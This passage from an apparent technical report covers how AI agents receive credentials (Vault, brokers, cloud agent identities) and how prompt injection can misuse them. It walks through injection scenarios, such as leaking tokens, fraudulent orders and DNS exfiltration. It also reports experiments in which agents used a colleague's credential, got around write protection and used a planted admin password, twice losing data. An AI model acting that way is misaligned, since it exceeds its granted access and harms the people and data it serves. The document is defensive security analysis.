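The tutorial's exercise can also be run without Auth0, using a local script that signs the tokens with a private key on the same machine. The script issues a token for one secret and then starts a coding agent in the same directory. If the agent can run commands there, it could run the script again with different details. The ceiling would still apply if the new token presented the agent as acting for Danielle, but the authorization details would no longer be independent evidence, because the agent could have chosen them. This setup is reasonable in a laboratory, but a production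 system should keep the signing key where the agent cannot use it.

Vault also evaluates the human's policy and the ceiling with the same policy engine, so one defect can weaken both checks. HashiCorp's release notes list several relevant fixes after general availability. Version 2.1.2 fixed inconsistent evaluation that could let a caller bypass a rule denying access. Version 2.2.1 fixed a flaw that could let another policy name resolve to the root policy, Vault's most powerful, and blocked such names in the agent registry. An organisation that installed 2.1.0 in September and never updated it would lack these fixes.

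A gateway can provide some of these checks for services that lack them. South recommends separating the component that intercepts a request from the one that decides whether to allow it, so that security staff can maintain the rules in one place. A gateway can read a detailed agent token, apply the rules and send an older service the API key it requires. The older service receives only that key, so the gateway has to keep the record of who made the request.

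### When one agent calls another

Danielle's reviewing agent might hand work to a deployment agent whose ceiling also covers production secrets. Injected text in a proposed code change could then lead the reviewing agent to ask the deployment agent for the production password. If the authorization server gives the deployment agent a token to read that password for Danielle, Vault releases the password, because Danielle's policy and the deployment agent's ceiling both allow the read and the details match. Vault doesn't check the reviewing agent's ceiling, because its documented procedure looks up the ceiling of the agent in the actor field, which here is the deployment agent.

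To prevent this, authority has to shrink or stay the same at every handover. If P₀ is the set of actions the person may take, the authority of the nth agent should be

Pₙ = Pₙ₋₁ ∩ Cₙ ∩ Tₙ

where Cₙ is that agent's ceiling, Tₙ is the part of the task the caller hands over, and ∩ means only the actions that the sets have in common. In this example, P₀ contains reading and changing every secret in both folders. The reviewing agent's ceiling and task reduce this to reading one GitHub token, which is P₁. The deployment agent can receive at most P₁. The production password is outside that set, whatever the deployment agent's own ceiling allows. The same principle applies to time, and a helper's token should not outlast its caller's.

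The authorization server is the natural place to enforce the rule, because it handles the caller's token and the requested one together. Otsuka and colleagues call the principle scope attenuation and identify two obstacles to enforcing it. No widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that every recipient can verify. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so a program often cannot determine whether one company's "manage documents" is narrower than another's "edit files". The token exchange standard lets an issuer nest earlier actors inside the entry for the current one, but services are not supposed to base access decisions on those earlier actors.

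According to Otsuka and colleagues, in many MCP deployments an agent that has authenticated to a server can use every tool on it, with no separate check for each tool. An agent whose authority has been narrowed to one small task may therefore still reach a tool that works with the server's much broader permissions.

Transaction tokens keep the original request fixed as it passes between a company's internal services. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) gives the example of an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. The service that receives the order sends its details and the customer's access token to a transaction token service. The token service decides what to include and signs a new token that identifies the customer, the action, the stock and the quantity. The sample token lasts six minutes.

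Each internal service passes the token on unchanged. An agent in the middle of the chain cannot change the order to 1,000 shares without invalidating the signature, provided the service that places the order compares it with the token. Because the token carries the same authority at every step, each service still needs its own policy for the agent that calls it.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that a thief can reuse a copied transaction token until it expires, unless services record each transaction number and refuse repeats. The token is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules. An internal program that starts a transaction itself may identify the user in an unsigned message, so the transaction token service has to decide which programs to trust. It should not accept an agent's claim about which user it serves without verifying it.

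*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a token that identifies the acting agent as well as the person. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) combine existing standards for agents rather than inventing a new protocol. They reason that agents are workloads and that identity must be settled before authorization, according to minutes of a June meeting (IETF, 2026). Much of this work was still in progress in the second half of 2026.

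| Specification | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange; Rich Authorization Requests | Published standards |
| Chaining identity across domains | Approved and awaiting publication in June 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Working group agreed; draft 11 of 30 July 2026 awaited a write-up before going to the IETF's steering group |
| WIMSE architecture | Working group draft 08 in July 2026 |
| WIMSE workload credentials | In last call, the final round of comments, in July 2026 |
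| Agent authentication and authorization | Adopted by the WIMSE group by September 2026 |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Individual proposal; the May 2026 revision expired on 23 November |

*OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) gives the status of identity chaining, and IETF slides give the status of the WIMSE architecture and credentials. The same IETF slides list presentations on recording each handover and on giving services proof of a person's authorization. Those two ideas come closest to what agents need, but in July they were proposals, each allotted five or ten minutes on the agenda.

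### Signals that end access early

A store that checks only the token cannot detect that an administrator has disabled Danielle's account. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, lets one service notify another of such a change. The store subscribes to the identity provider's events. When an account is disabled or a session is revoked, the provider sends a signed message identifying the person or session, and the store refuses further requests linked to that person or session.

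Delegation makes the last step harder. The store has to find every token issued for Danielle, including those that helper agents hold, so each exchange must preserve the subject field. If a helper received a token in its own name, a message about Danielle will not match it.

Since version 2.1.0, Vault has let administrators revoke an individual OAuth token before it expires. A company could run a small program that receives the signals and calls Vault's revocation function. The revocation applies only to Vault, so other services that accept the token will continue to do so. South adds that when a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's current credentials, delete its identity, and pass that deletion on to every connected system. Otherwise, the agent may obtain new tokens.

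Once the store has released a secret, revocation and deletion cannot recover it. If the agent read the GitHub token a minute before an administrator disabled Danielle's account, the agent still has a copy, and someone must revoke the token at GitHub. Dynamic secrets and credential brokers reduce this problem.

### When every check passes and the act is still wrong

Prompt injection can succeed even when all three of Vault's checks work correctly. Suppose hidden instructions in a code change tell Danielle's agent to post the GitHub token in a public comment. The agent requests that token for every review, so Vault releases it as usual. Vault's audit log records Danielle, the agent, the policies that granted access and the exact authorization details, but the entry looks the same as one for an ordinary review because the agent posts the token after Vault releases it.

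The "read-only" ceiling can also give a false sense of safety. It prevents the agent from changing secrets in Vault, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with the secrets it reads. The GitHub token must allow the agent to post comments, and if somebody gave the token broader permissions, the agent can also use it to delete code.

Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent among five gaps that they believe engineering alone will not close. This seems too pessimistic for some tasks. "Buy 100 Microsoft shares" consists almost entirely of values that a service can compare with the order it receives. "Fix this bug" is much harder to check, since it may legitimately involve reading dozens of files, running unfamiliar programs and changing code that nobody mentioned. An administrator can list the permitted resources for both tasks, but the list comes close to describing what the person wants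 only for the share purchase.

The company could give the agent a narrower task. The agent could read the code and draft comments without any GitHub token, while a fixed program posts the text to the one page under review. The agent would then have no token to reveal if it followed the injected instruction. It could still write a misleading review, but it could not delete the repository.

Defining tasks narrowly takes preparation and makes the agent less flexible. Somebody has to decide which secrets and operations each kind of task needs, and keep the list current as the software changes. If a team runs 50 reviews a day and one in five needs something the list omits, the agent stops ten times a day. Each stop pressures the administrator to widen the permission for everyone, and injected text could then get the agent to misuse more secrets and operations.

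The other common response is to require a person's approval before an irreversible action. OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) allows this when the person is no longer at the keyboard. The agent's software sends a request to the identity provider, which asks the person to approve it on a registered phone or other device and issues a token if they agree. South favours this for long-running agents because the agent can continue with other work while it waits.

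The request can include a message explaining the action, which South presents as a way to help people decide. But a message written by the agent has the same weakness as a stated purpose. An agent under an attacker's influence could describe deleting a database as "remove temporary test data". The service that will carry out the action should therefore generate the description from the actual operation, for example "delete the customer database, 2.1 million records".

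Approval also takes up people's attention. Ten agents that each ask 20 times an hour produce a request every 18 seconds, too many for anyone to examine properly. South expects people to approve such requests by reflex, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that CIBA cannot keep pace with autonomous agents. If people had to approve only requests that concern something irreversible, and these were one in a hundred, the same ten agents would produce two an hour, which one person could consider carefully.

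Deciding what counts as irreversible takes judgement. Deletions and payments are obvious candidates. Reading a secret is a less obvious one, but nobody can undo the disclosure, and replacing the secret may take hours. Requiring approval for every secret would again produce too many requests, so for most companies it makes more sense to require approval at the service that deletes the data or sends the money. That service receives the details of the action, whereas the secret store receives only an agent's request for a password.

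An approval should also cover one exact operation. If Danielle approves merging a code change and the agent then edits the change, the approval should no longer work. The authorization server can write a hash of the approved version into the authorization details, and the service can reject any other version. Every correction then needs a new approval, even a one-word fix to a comment.

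## Ways of giving an agent access: fetch, mint or broker

A secret store's checks end when it releases a secret, so a company also has to decide which program receives the secret. Suppose Omar, who works in customer support, asks an agent to replace a damaged parcel. The agent looks up the customer's address in a database, then orders a delivery from an outside courier. The courier's service accepts only an API key, and the key has no expiry date.

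The company could let the agent fetch a stored database password and the courier's key. It could have the store mint a database password, a dynamic secret created for this agent and this user. Or it could use a credential broker, which adds the credentials to requests after they leave the agent. In the minting design below, the password goes to a tool server, a separate program that runs queries for the agent.

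| | Fetch | Mint | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the database password is | The agent's process, and sometimes the model's context | The tool server's process | The broker |
| Where the courier's key is | The agent's process, and sometimes the model's context | The tool server's process | The broker |
| Who can copy them | Anyone who can run code beside the agent or read its logs | An intruder in the tool server | An intruder in the broker |
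| What expires | The agent's token, but neither secret | The database password, but not the key | The agent's session, but not the key |
| What the audit record shows | Which role read which secret | Which user and agent received each database password | Each request and whether the broker allowed it |
| What a misled agent can do | Use or publish both secrets | Call any function the tool server offers | Send any request the broker's rules allow |

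Most descriptions of these designs come from companies that sell them. Infisical and Kong sell brokers, HashiCorp sells Vault, and AWS, Microsoft and Google sell platforms for running agents. Their documentation is good evidence of where a credential goes, but not of how well a design withstands attack.

### Fetching a stored secret

If a tool returns the database password to the model as text, agent software usually resends it to the model's provider at every later step, along with the rest of the context.

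It is safer for ordinary code in the agent's program to fetch the secret, so that the model only requests an action, such as sending a parcel. AWS supports this on Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The code sends the name of a stored credential and the workload's identity token, and the reply contains the API key itself, according to AWS's *GetResourceApiKey*. In AWS's sample code for writing to Google Drive, a function in the agent's program receives an access token as an argument.

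AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* describes the service as helping to prevent agents from directly accessing long-term secrets. For an API key, this is true only if "agent" means the model, because the agent's program receives the key.

The difference matters if the agent can run commands. Developers often put keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. The agent can list them all with one command, and the output goes into the model's context. Code running under the same user account can sometimes read the agent's memory too. Keys may also be in files. AWS's *Configure credential provider* says that the AgentCore command-line tool saves an OAuth connection's client secret in a file in the project directory, where a coding agent could read it.

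AWS handles payment credentials more strictly. It keeps the keys for the payment services Coinbase CDP and Stripe Privy in Secrets Manager and gives agents only the names of the entries, so an agent that publishes a name does not disclose a key.

As in the earlier database example, the fetched secrets keep working after the agent's identity token expires. The store's log shows only that the agent's role read two secrets. A thief's order and Omar's appear in the courier's log under the same key, so investigators may have only the network address to tell them apart.

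Fetching works with every service, requires no extra server, and leaves the developer with little to maintain. For an agent that reads only trusted material and can't run commands, the added risk compared with an ordinary program is fairly small.

### Minting a database password for one user

HashiCorp's "validated pattern", a recommended architecture with sample code and logs, keeps the password in the tool server. Lynch and Panchal use a product database as their example, and the exchange works the same way for Omar's request.

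Omar logs in to a web application through Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, and the application passes his token to the agent. The agent exchanges that token at Entra ID for one addressed to the tool server. The tool server verifies the new token and uses it to log in to Vault. Vault confirms that the token names the expected tool server and agent, then assigns policies according to Omar's groups. The tool server requests database credentials, and Vault creates a username and password with the permissions those policies allow. The tool server then runs the query and returns the customer's address to the agent.

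An intruder in the agent's container would find Omar's tokens but no database password. In Lynch and Panchal's example, the exchanged token lasts about 85 minutes. Unless the company restricts access to the tool server by other means, the intruder could copy that token and use it to request queries as Omar's agent until it expires.

The audit record is the pattern's best feature. In the sample logs, a user named Bob asks for a list of products, and the web application, agent, tool server and Vault all record the same correlation identifier. Vault's login entry also contains Bob's email address, taken from his signed token. Vault replaces passwords and usernames in its log with keyed hashes. An investigator who finds a suspicious username in the database's own log can have Vault compute the matching hash, then search Vault's log for it to find the entry that created the account and trace that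 entry to Bob.

The correlation identifier is weaker evidence than the email address, because each application attaches it without signing it. An intruder in the tool server could label a query with another user's identifier.

The permissions granted for Bob's request were also broader than the task needed. He asked only for a list, but Vault issued credentials for reading and writing because his groups allow both. The token exchange has the same weakness. The sample request to Entra ID is for permission to read products, but the returned token also permits creating, changing or deleting them.

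How much a misled agent can do with these permissions depends on the tool server. If the server only looks up one customer's address at a time, the agent can't change any records, even though the database password would allow it. If the server accepts any database command the agent writes, hidden text in a customer's complaint could lead the agent to delete every record that Omar's groups are allowed to delete. Minting short-lived passwords for such a server protects the password much better than the data.

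The sample exchange also begins with a static secret. The agent identifies itself to Entra ID with a client secret, effectively the application's password. For agents with their own identities in Entra ID, Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* warns against client secrets and recommends managed identities, whose credentials Azure stores and rotates automatically.

Vault can't mint a key for the courier, because the courier decides which keys it accepts. The tool server has to read the existing key from Vault's key-value store instead. This keeps the key away from the agent, but the courier can't tell which user placed each order.

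### Keeping the key in a broker

Infisical's *Agent Vault* describes a broker, still in preview, that runs as a proxy between the agent and other services. The agent sends the courier an ordinary request without a usable key, and the proxy inserts the real one. The proxy can supply database credentials the same way, so Omar's agent doesn't have to receive the database password either.

An administrator defines an "access bundle", a list of services the agent may reach, and can limit each service to certain request types, addresses or tools. Infisical's example for an on-call engineer's agent includes four of the 12 tools for the issue tracker Linear and excludes the payment service Stripe.

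The agent holds a session token for the broker, and an administrator can revoke the token while the agent is running. Sessions can last for days even with a broker. Infisical's examples include one session of 30 minutes and another with more than six days left. Anyone who copies the token and can reach the proxy may be able to send requests through it until the session ends.

Kong made a similar product, Token Vault, generally available on 9 November 2026. According to Kong, as reported in *Kong launches Token Vault to secure AI agent access* (Mitchell, 2026), the agent authenticates with its own identity and Kong decides which systems it may use. Token Vault supplies the credential when the agent sends a permitted request.

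AWS can act as a broker, using the same stored key that it gives agents in the fetch design. According to AWS's *Setting up Outbound Auth*, the AgentCore gateway puts the key in a request header or in the web address, depending on what the outside service accepts. If the service accepts both, the header is better because web servers often log full addresses.

An administrator gives the gateway's role permission to read the key. If the agent's role still has that permission from an earlier design, a misled agent can bypass the gateway and fetch the key directly. A company switching to a broker therefore has to remove the agent's old permission. It should also replace the courier's key, because old copies may remain in logs or files.

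A broker can produce a fuller record than the store's log in the fetch design. Infisical's session log records the time and destination of each request, the agent that made it, and the person the agent acted for. It marks each request as brokered (the proxy added a credential), passed through (the proxy did not add one) or blocked. Omar's task would appear as a database query followed by an order to the courier. The log also includes database commands, which can contain customers' details, so the company has to protect the log. Infisical encrypts the entries before they leave the company's network.

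### What an agent can still do through a broker

A broker prevents the agent from copying the key, but the agent can still use it. If the agent follows hidden instructions in a complaint to send laptops to a stranger's address, the broker adds the key to that order too. At one order per second, the agent could place 1,800 orders in a 30-minute session.

Limiting the agent to the courier's ordering function would not help, because the fraudulent order uses the same function as a proper one. The broker, or a service in front of it, would have to check each order's contents. It could allow at most two parcels per complaint and require the delivery address to match the customer's record. Someone has to write such rules for each outside service and update them when the service changes.

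An agent can sometimes obtain a key despite the broker. Some services let a customer create API keys through the same interface and return the new key in the reply. Others repeat parts of a request in their error messages, which can include the credential the broker inserted. An administrator can block the functions that manage keys, and the broker can remove the credential it inserted from replies before passing them to the agent.

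To add a header, a proxy usually has to decrypt the agent's request and open its own encrypted connection to the courier. The broker therefore handles customer data as well as many agents' keys, which makes it a valuable target.

Suppose ten agents use five different keys each. An attacker who takes over one agent in the fetch design gets five keys, while an attacker who takes over the broker gets all 50. If the yearly chance of a takeover is p for each agent and q for the broker, the expected number of keys stolen per year is 50p with fetching and 50q with the broker. The broker therefore lowers the average loss if q is less than p, which is plausible because a broker runs fixed code and does not follow instructions in the text it handles. But the worst single theft is ten times as large with the broker, and all ten agents stop if it fails.

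The broker's location affects how likely a takeover is. If it runs in the agent's own container, an agent that can run commands may be able to read the keys from the broker's memory. Infisical's proxy can run beside the agent's sandbox, as a separate Kubernetes service, or on its own machine. A separate machine gives better isolation but adds a network connection that can fail.

### Agent identities from AWS, Microsoft and Google

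The three largest cloud providers now give agents their own identities. These identities help a store or broker tell which agent is calling, but they don't determine whether the agent receives the secret.

AWS announced its version as a preview on 1 December 2026. It issues SPIFFE identities to agents and other workloads after comparing their running environment with a template, according to 林, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (2026). Signed tokens last at most an hour. Certificates last 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten this to one hour. The preview works on EKS and on AgentCore's agent runtime and gateway.

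Separate identities limit damage only if the permissions differ too. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that an agent with a broad role can do everything that role allows, whatever its identity is called. If Omar's agent and a payroll agent have different names but share a role that can read every secret, investigators can tell them apart afterwards, but either agent can still read the other's secrets. In September, Mascellino's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (2026) reported that flaws in the platform's software can also expose credentials.

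Agents on employees' laptops are harder to identify, since they often use the employee's own login. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how an identity provider can add fields to a login token stating whether an agent is acting, which one, and in which session. AWS then includes these fields in CloudTrail. Several coding agents already put a session identifier in an environment variable, and Steele reasons that agents are generally not malicious and don't hide their presence. These identifiers are good enough for working out which agent deleted a file by mistake, but they are weaker evidence after an attack, because injected text could lead the agent to clear the variable before calling AWS.

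Microsoft says an agent identity in its Entra ID service has no credentials of its own. A "blueprint", a template from which a company can create many agent identities, holds the credentials and obtains tokens for those identities. The security firm Compass Security (2026) tested the service and could not add credentials directly to an agent identity.

This leaves administrators with fewer credentials to manage, but each one is more valuable to an attacker. If 30 agents share a blueprint, someone who steals its client secret could request tokens for all 30. Microsoft explains that OAuth permissions an administrator grants to the blueprint also apply to its agents. A permission intended for one agent should therefore go to that agent's identity.

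Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, performs the whole token exchange when an agent uses a tool, so developers do not manage the tokens themselves. This resembles a broker for services that accept Entra ID tokens. Omar's courier does not accept them, so its key would still have to be stored somewhere.

The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and directory data, record an agent's requests as an application's, or as a user's if the agent has its own user account. According to Microsoft, an investigator has to match these entries with the sign-in logs to find out which ones came from agents.

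Google's auth manager usually works like the fetch design, although Google calls it an "authentication broker". According to Google Cloud, when an agent calls an outside tool, Google's agent software gets the API key from the auth manager and attaches it to the request. The key enters the agent's process but normally stays out of the model's context. The gateway configuration described earlier is an exception for users' credentials. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* lists the auth manager as a preview and agent identity on Google's Agent Runtime as generally available.

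When a company replaces an agent on Google Cloud, the replacement receives a new identifier even if its name and code are the same, so it does not inherit the old agent's permissions. The old permissions remain as inactive entries until administrators remove them by hand. Google Cloud binds tokens to certificates by default, but administrators can turn this off, for example when several agents need to share a token. Google Cloud says such cases are rare. Without the binding, the agents share an ordinary bearer token.

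### A Kubernetes design that assumes a hostile agent

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes an architecture for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. It assumes that an attacker controls every action the agent chooses. The agent can reach a gateway and the model's service but not the cluster's API server. Tool servers behind the gateway fetch the secrets they need from a store and never include them in their replies.

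The gateway checks the arguments of each tool call as well as the tool's name. It might let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, but not set the number to zero, which would shut the program down. Kubernetes checks the change again when it arrives. For Omar's task, a similar gateway rule could compare the parcel's destination with the customer's record.

The design also divides the work between a reader agent, which sees untrusted material but can't make changes, and a planner agent, which can request changes but receives only the reader's summary. The reader would reduce the customer's complaint to a few facts, such as an order number and the word "damaged". A command hidden in the complaint would then be less likely to reach the planner, but the reader could still pass on a false order number.

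Podala Narasimha evaluates the architecture by listing which controls address each of ten threats and describing four attacks step by step. The paper does not measure attack success rates, delays or costs, but it proposes experiments that would.

Two of the sample rules show why such tests would be worthwhile. The second check in Kubernetes covers only requests from accounts in the agents' own namespace, a named division of the cluster. But the tool servers make the requests, and their accounts are in a different namespace, so the rule as written would not apply to them. The paper recommends covering both groups of accounts, so an administrator who copied the sample would need to add the tool servers' accounts.

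The sample network rule lets the agent look up any domain name. Unless the company filters these lookups, a misled agent could look up a name that contains a customer's details under an attacker's domain, and the attacker's name server would receive them. Data can also leave through the model's service, because the agent has to send it whatever is in the context. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that second route, and that no policy can determine whether a permitted action is wise.

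### Hardware keys and signed mandates

People can now log in to many websites with passkeys. A passkey is a private key kept on a phone or computer, often in secure hardware, and the browser lets it work only on the site it was created for. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys because each login requires a person to act. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes an equivalent for agents.

The Authenticator is a separate program that creates a different key pair for each agent and service and keeps the private keys in secure hardware. Before the agent can use a key, a person signs a mandate with their passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time.

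Suppose the courier supported this system. When Omar's agent wants to order a parcel, the software that launched it reads the courier's address from the live connection, so the model can't substitute another. The Authenticator checks the order against the mandate and signs it. The courier verifies the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived, sender-constrained token. Each signature includes a counter that must increase, so a repeated number suggests someone has copied the key.

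If the mandate requires approval for expensive parcels, Omar sees the exact order on his phone, and his approval covers only that order. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second agent's mandate can't allow anything the first agent's doesn't. The Authenticator also records everything it signs or refuses. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, which makes a missing record detectable.

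This design would protect against theft better than any of those above, because no reusable secret enters the agent. It would be less effective against misuse, as Ganesan accepts that an attacker who steers the agent can still misuse any service the mandate permits. Another program on the same laptop could also request a signature. The Authenticator refuses programs it did not launch, but an attacker with administrator rights could defeat that check.

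Nobody has yet built a full version of the system. Ganesan argues informally that it would meet its security goals and judges that it would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two. Ganesan also chose the incidents, so these ratings help explain the design but are weak evidence that it works. The ratings also depend on the services involved adopting the system. For services that don't, Ganesan proposes a broker that keeps their tokens away from the model.

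### Services that accept only a key

As long as the courier requires an API key, some program has to hold that key, and the company can only choose which one. This is true even of agent access that vendors sometimes describe as "secretless".

Ganesan cites an analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. These figures somewhat overstate how often a static key is the only option, since a developer may have chosen one for a service that also accepts OAuth. Even so, most companies will probably need somewhere to keep static keys for the foreseeable future.

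A broker or tool server is the best place for such a key if the agent reads material from strangers or can run commands. Keeping the key there also makes it easier to replace. With Infisical, running agents use a new value without a restart, so the company changes one entry instead of ten copies. If the courier allows two valid keys at once, the company can add the new key to the broker and check that deliveries still work before cancelling the old one.

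The company can reduce the damage further with whatever controls the courier provides, such as a separate key for each agent, a restriction to the broker's network address, or a daily spending limit. If the courier offers only one unrestricted key per customer, every agent shares it, and cancelling it after a leak stops all the company's deliveries until it is replaced.

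## What controlled experiments show

Researchers can give agents fake secrets and simulated services to measure how often the agents misuse a credential and how many attacks a gateway stops. Vendor documentation can describe where a credential goes, but it can't provide these measurements.

### aiAuthZ: tying each tool call to a person

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested a gateway that runs on a machine outside the agent's control and allows or refuses each tool call. The user's software signs every message with that user's secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, a timestamp and a single-use number. By default, the gateway rejects a message if its timestamp is more than five minutes off.

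When the agent calls a tool, it must cite the latest verified message in the session. The gateway then checks the sender's role, the call's arguments (such as a file path or recipient) and a limit on the number of calls. An attacker can inject a claim that the owner approved a deletion, but it has no effect because the gateway identifies the sender only by the signature. Each message also expires after a set time, so the agent loses its authority unless the person sends another.

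The attacks come from an earlier study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. Kodathala adapted eight scenarios from it and ran each five times on 15 models. Kodathala counted an attempt if a model made the dangerous call in any of the five runs. This makes models look less safe than a single run would, since a model with a 13% chance of making the call has an even chance of making it at least once in five runs.

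Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, was the most expensive model in the test and refused four, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused three. Across all 15 models, there were 116 combinations of model and attack. The model attempted the attack in 44 of them, and the gateway blocked every attempt.

That last result was almost certain because Kodathala told the gateway that the caller was not the owner, and the gateway's rules reserve the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala acknowledges this and stresses instead that the outcome was the same for every model. But the same person chose the attacks and wrote the rules, so the score doesn't measure how the gateway would handle an attack its designer had not considered.

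A content-safety classifier, which looks for harmful text, flagged four of the eight attacks. The other four read like ordinary requests and were attacks only because the sender lacked the authority to make them. Eight attacks are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

The comparison with simpler designs is more informative. On nine cases from the earlier study, the full gateway blocked all of them. A design with rules about arguments but no identity check blocked four. In the other five, an attacker posed as someone else and used a tool that the owner legitimately needs, so a rule that stopped the attacker would also have stopped the owner. A design with delegation tokens but no rules about arguments blocked none, which illustrates that recording who delegated authority stops nothing unless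 some service also applies rules to the call. This result doesn't count against the delegation protocol itself, because Kodathala wrote simplified versions of both rival designs and the protocol is meant to work alongside a separate policy engine.

Kodathala also used AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that hides injected instructions in simulated bank, mail, chat and travel services. In 20 pairings of a banking task with an attack, neither of two 2026 models completed an attack, even without a defence. The gateway blocked seven harmful calls that the models attempted, but it also blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee, which cut task completion without an attack from 100% to 80%. The identity check blocked none of these calls, because the user's request and the injected instruction both reached the gateway under the user's name. The gateway blocked them using its list of approved payees.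 An attacker who knew the list could try to misuse a payment it allows, but the benchmark's attacks don't adapt in this way.

The gateway needed at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, while the models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to respond. The decision time almost certainly excludes the network trip to a separate machine, which normally takes longer than 0.03 milliseconds even within one data centre. Even with that trip included, the gateway's delay would be small compared with the model's response time.

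A more serious problem appeared in tests with two agent products. If the agent kept its built-in file, web and command tools, it used them to perform the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. A company has to disable such tools or keep the secrets on the gateway, so that any call that bypasses the gateway has no credential.

### What agents do with credentials they find

An agent may misuse a credential even when no attacker is involved. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and cut each one off partway. A second model then continued the session by playing the user and inventing the results of the agent's commands. In the continuation, the user asks the agent to publish its changes, but the service rejects the agent's credential. A nearby file contains a valid credential belonging to a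 named colleague.

Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ran all 100 sessions and used the colleague's credential in one to six of them, DeepSeek most often. In one run, the DeepSeek model switched accounts after noting that this might be risky. When the user objected to the use of her account, it used the account again to withdraw the change. In some runs the agent never found the credential, so the rate among agents that saw it must be higher. A model from DeepSeek's family judged the runs, but a person who checked ten of them agreed with its verdict on all ten.

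Lim and Neo also tested a written prohibition. When a file was write-protected, the three models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. After they added a project rule against this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 runs. Written rules are worth having, but a company can't rely on them to protect a password.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran a much larger test with four small open models on simulated shop databases. Each agent had an account with limited permissions, and one database table contained an administrator's username and password. The table below shows what the agents did in the 4,032 trials.

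| Stage | Trials | Share of the stage above |
|---|---|---|
| Agent worked with limited permissions | 4,032 | |
| Agent queried the table | 384 | 9.5% |
| Password appeared in the results | 106 | 28% |
| Agent used the password | 24 | 23% |

Agents used the password in 24 trials, which was 0.6% of all trials but nearly a quarter of those in which they saw it. In 23 of the 24, the database had first refused something the agent tried to do. Eighteen came from one task, in which the user asked for a change to the database's structure that the agent's own account could not make. Two of the 24 ended in permanent data loss.

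Kaya and colleagues counted these uses after the experiment. Their planned test was a different task, designed to tempt agents into using the password, and no agent used it in 288 trials. None of those agents had seen the password, so this result is not evidence that they showed restraint. In 127 of the trials, agents instead tried administrator accounts whose names they had guessed, and the databases rejected every attempt.

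The planted password was a static secret. A dynamic one would have been useless to the agents if it had expired before they found it.

Agents can leak far more secrets when an attacker asks for them. *ClawSafety* (2026) planted fake secrets in an agent's workspace and sent it emails that appeared to come from colleagues whose names it had. In a sample of eight cases with five secrets each, the agent disclosed all 40. These disclosures are closer to eight independent observations than to 40, because an agent that discloses one secret in a case will probably disclose the rest.

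Attacks also succeeded more often in longer conversations. In eight financial cases, the success rate against Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was 50% after ten turns and 77.5% after 64. Short tests may therefore make an agent look safer than it would be after a day's work with a team. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that no benchmarks yet measure how secrets leak in realistic software development.

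Agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studied this with simulated tools, on tasks that a weaker tool could always complete. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of 544 scenarios.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested eight models on the same number of scenarios each and told the agents how powerful each tool was. This lowered the rate at which agents chose unnecessarily powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. However, most models only tried the ordinary tools first and used the powerful ones later. When the agents were also instructed to use the least power necessary, the best configuration completed 51.1% of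 scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%. In the rest, the agent used a risky tool or failed to finish.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

A fair test of permissions has to separate the model's requests from what the service allows. Otherwise, one set of permissions may look better only because the model happened to make safer requests in that test. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates the two by recording each request once and sending the identical request to a simulated service under four sets of conditions.

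Hagverdiyev compared four ways of authorizing requests, using 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and ran each scenario ten times on five small models. The first used a broad bearer token with a valid signature, the right audience and an expiry time, but no limit on actions or resources. The second used a token that listed the actions and resources the task required. The third added sender constraint to that token, and in the fourth an external policy program checked the request. The figures below cover the requests that models made after reading injected text.

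| Model | Valid decisions | Requests outside the task | Executed with the broad token | Executed under the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 0 |

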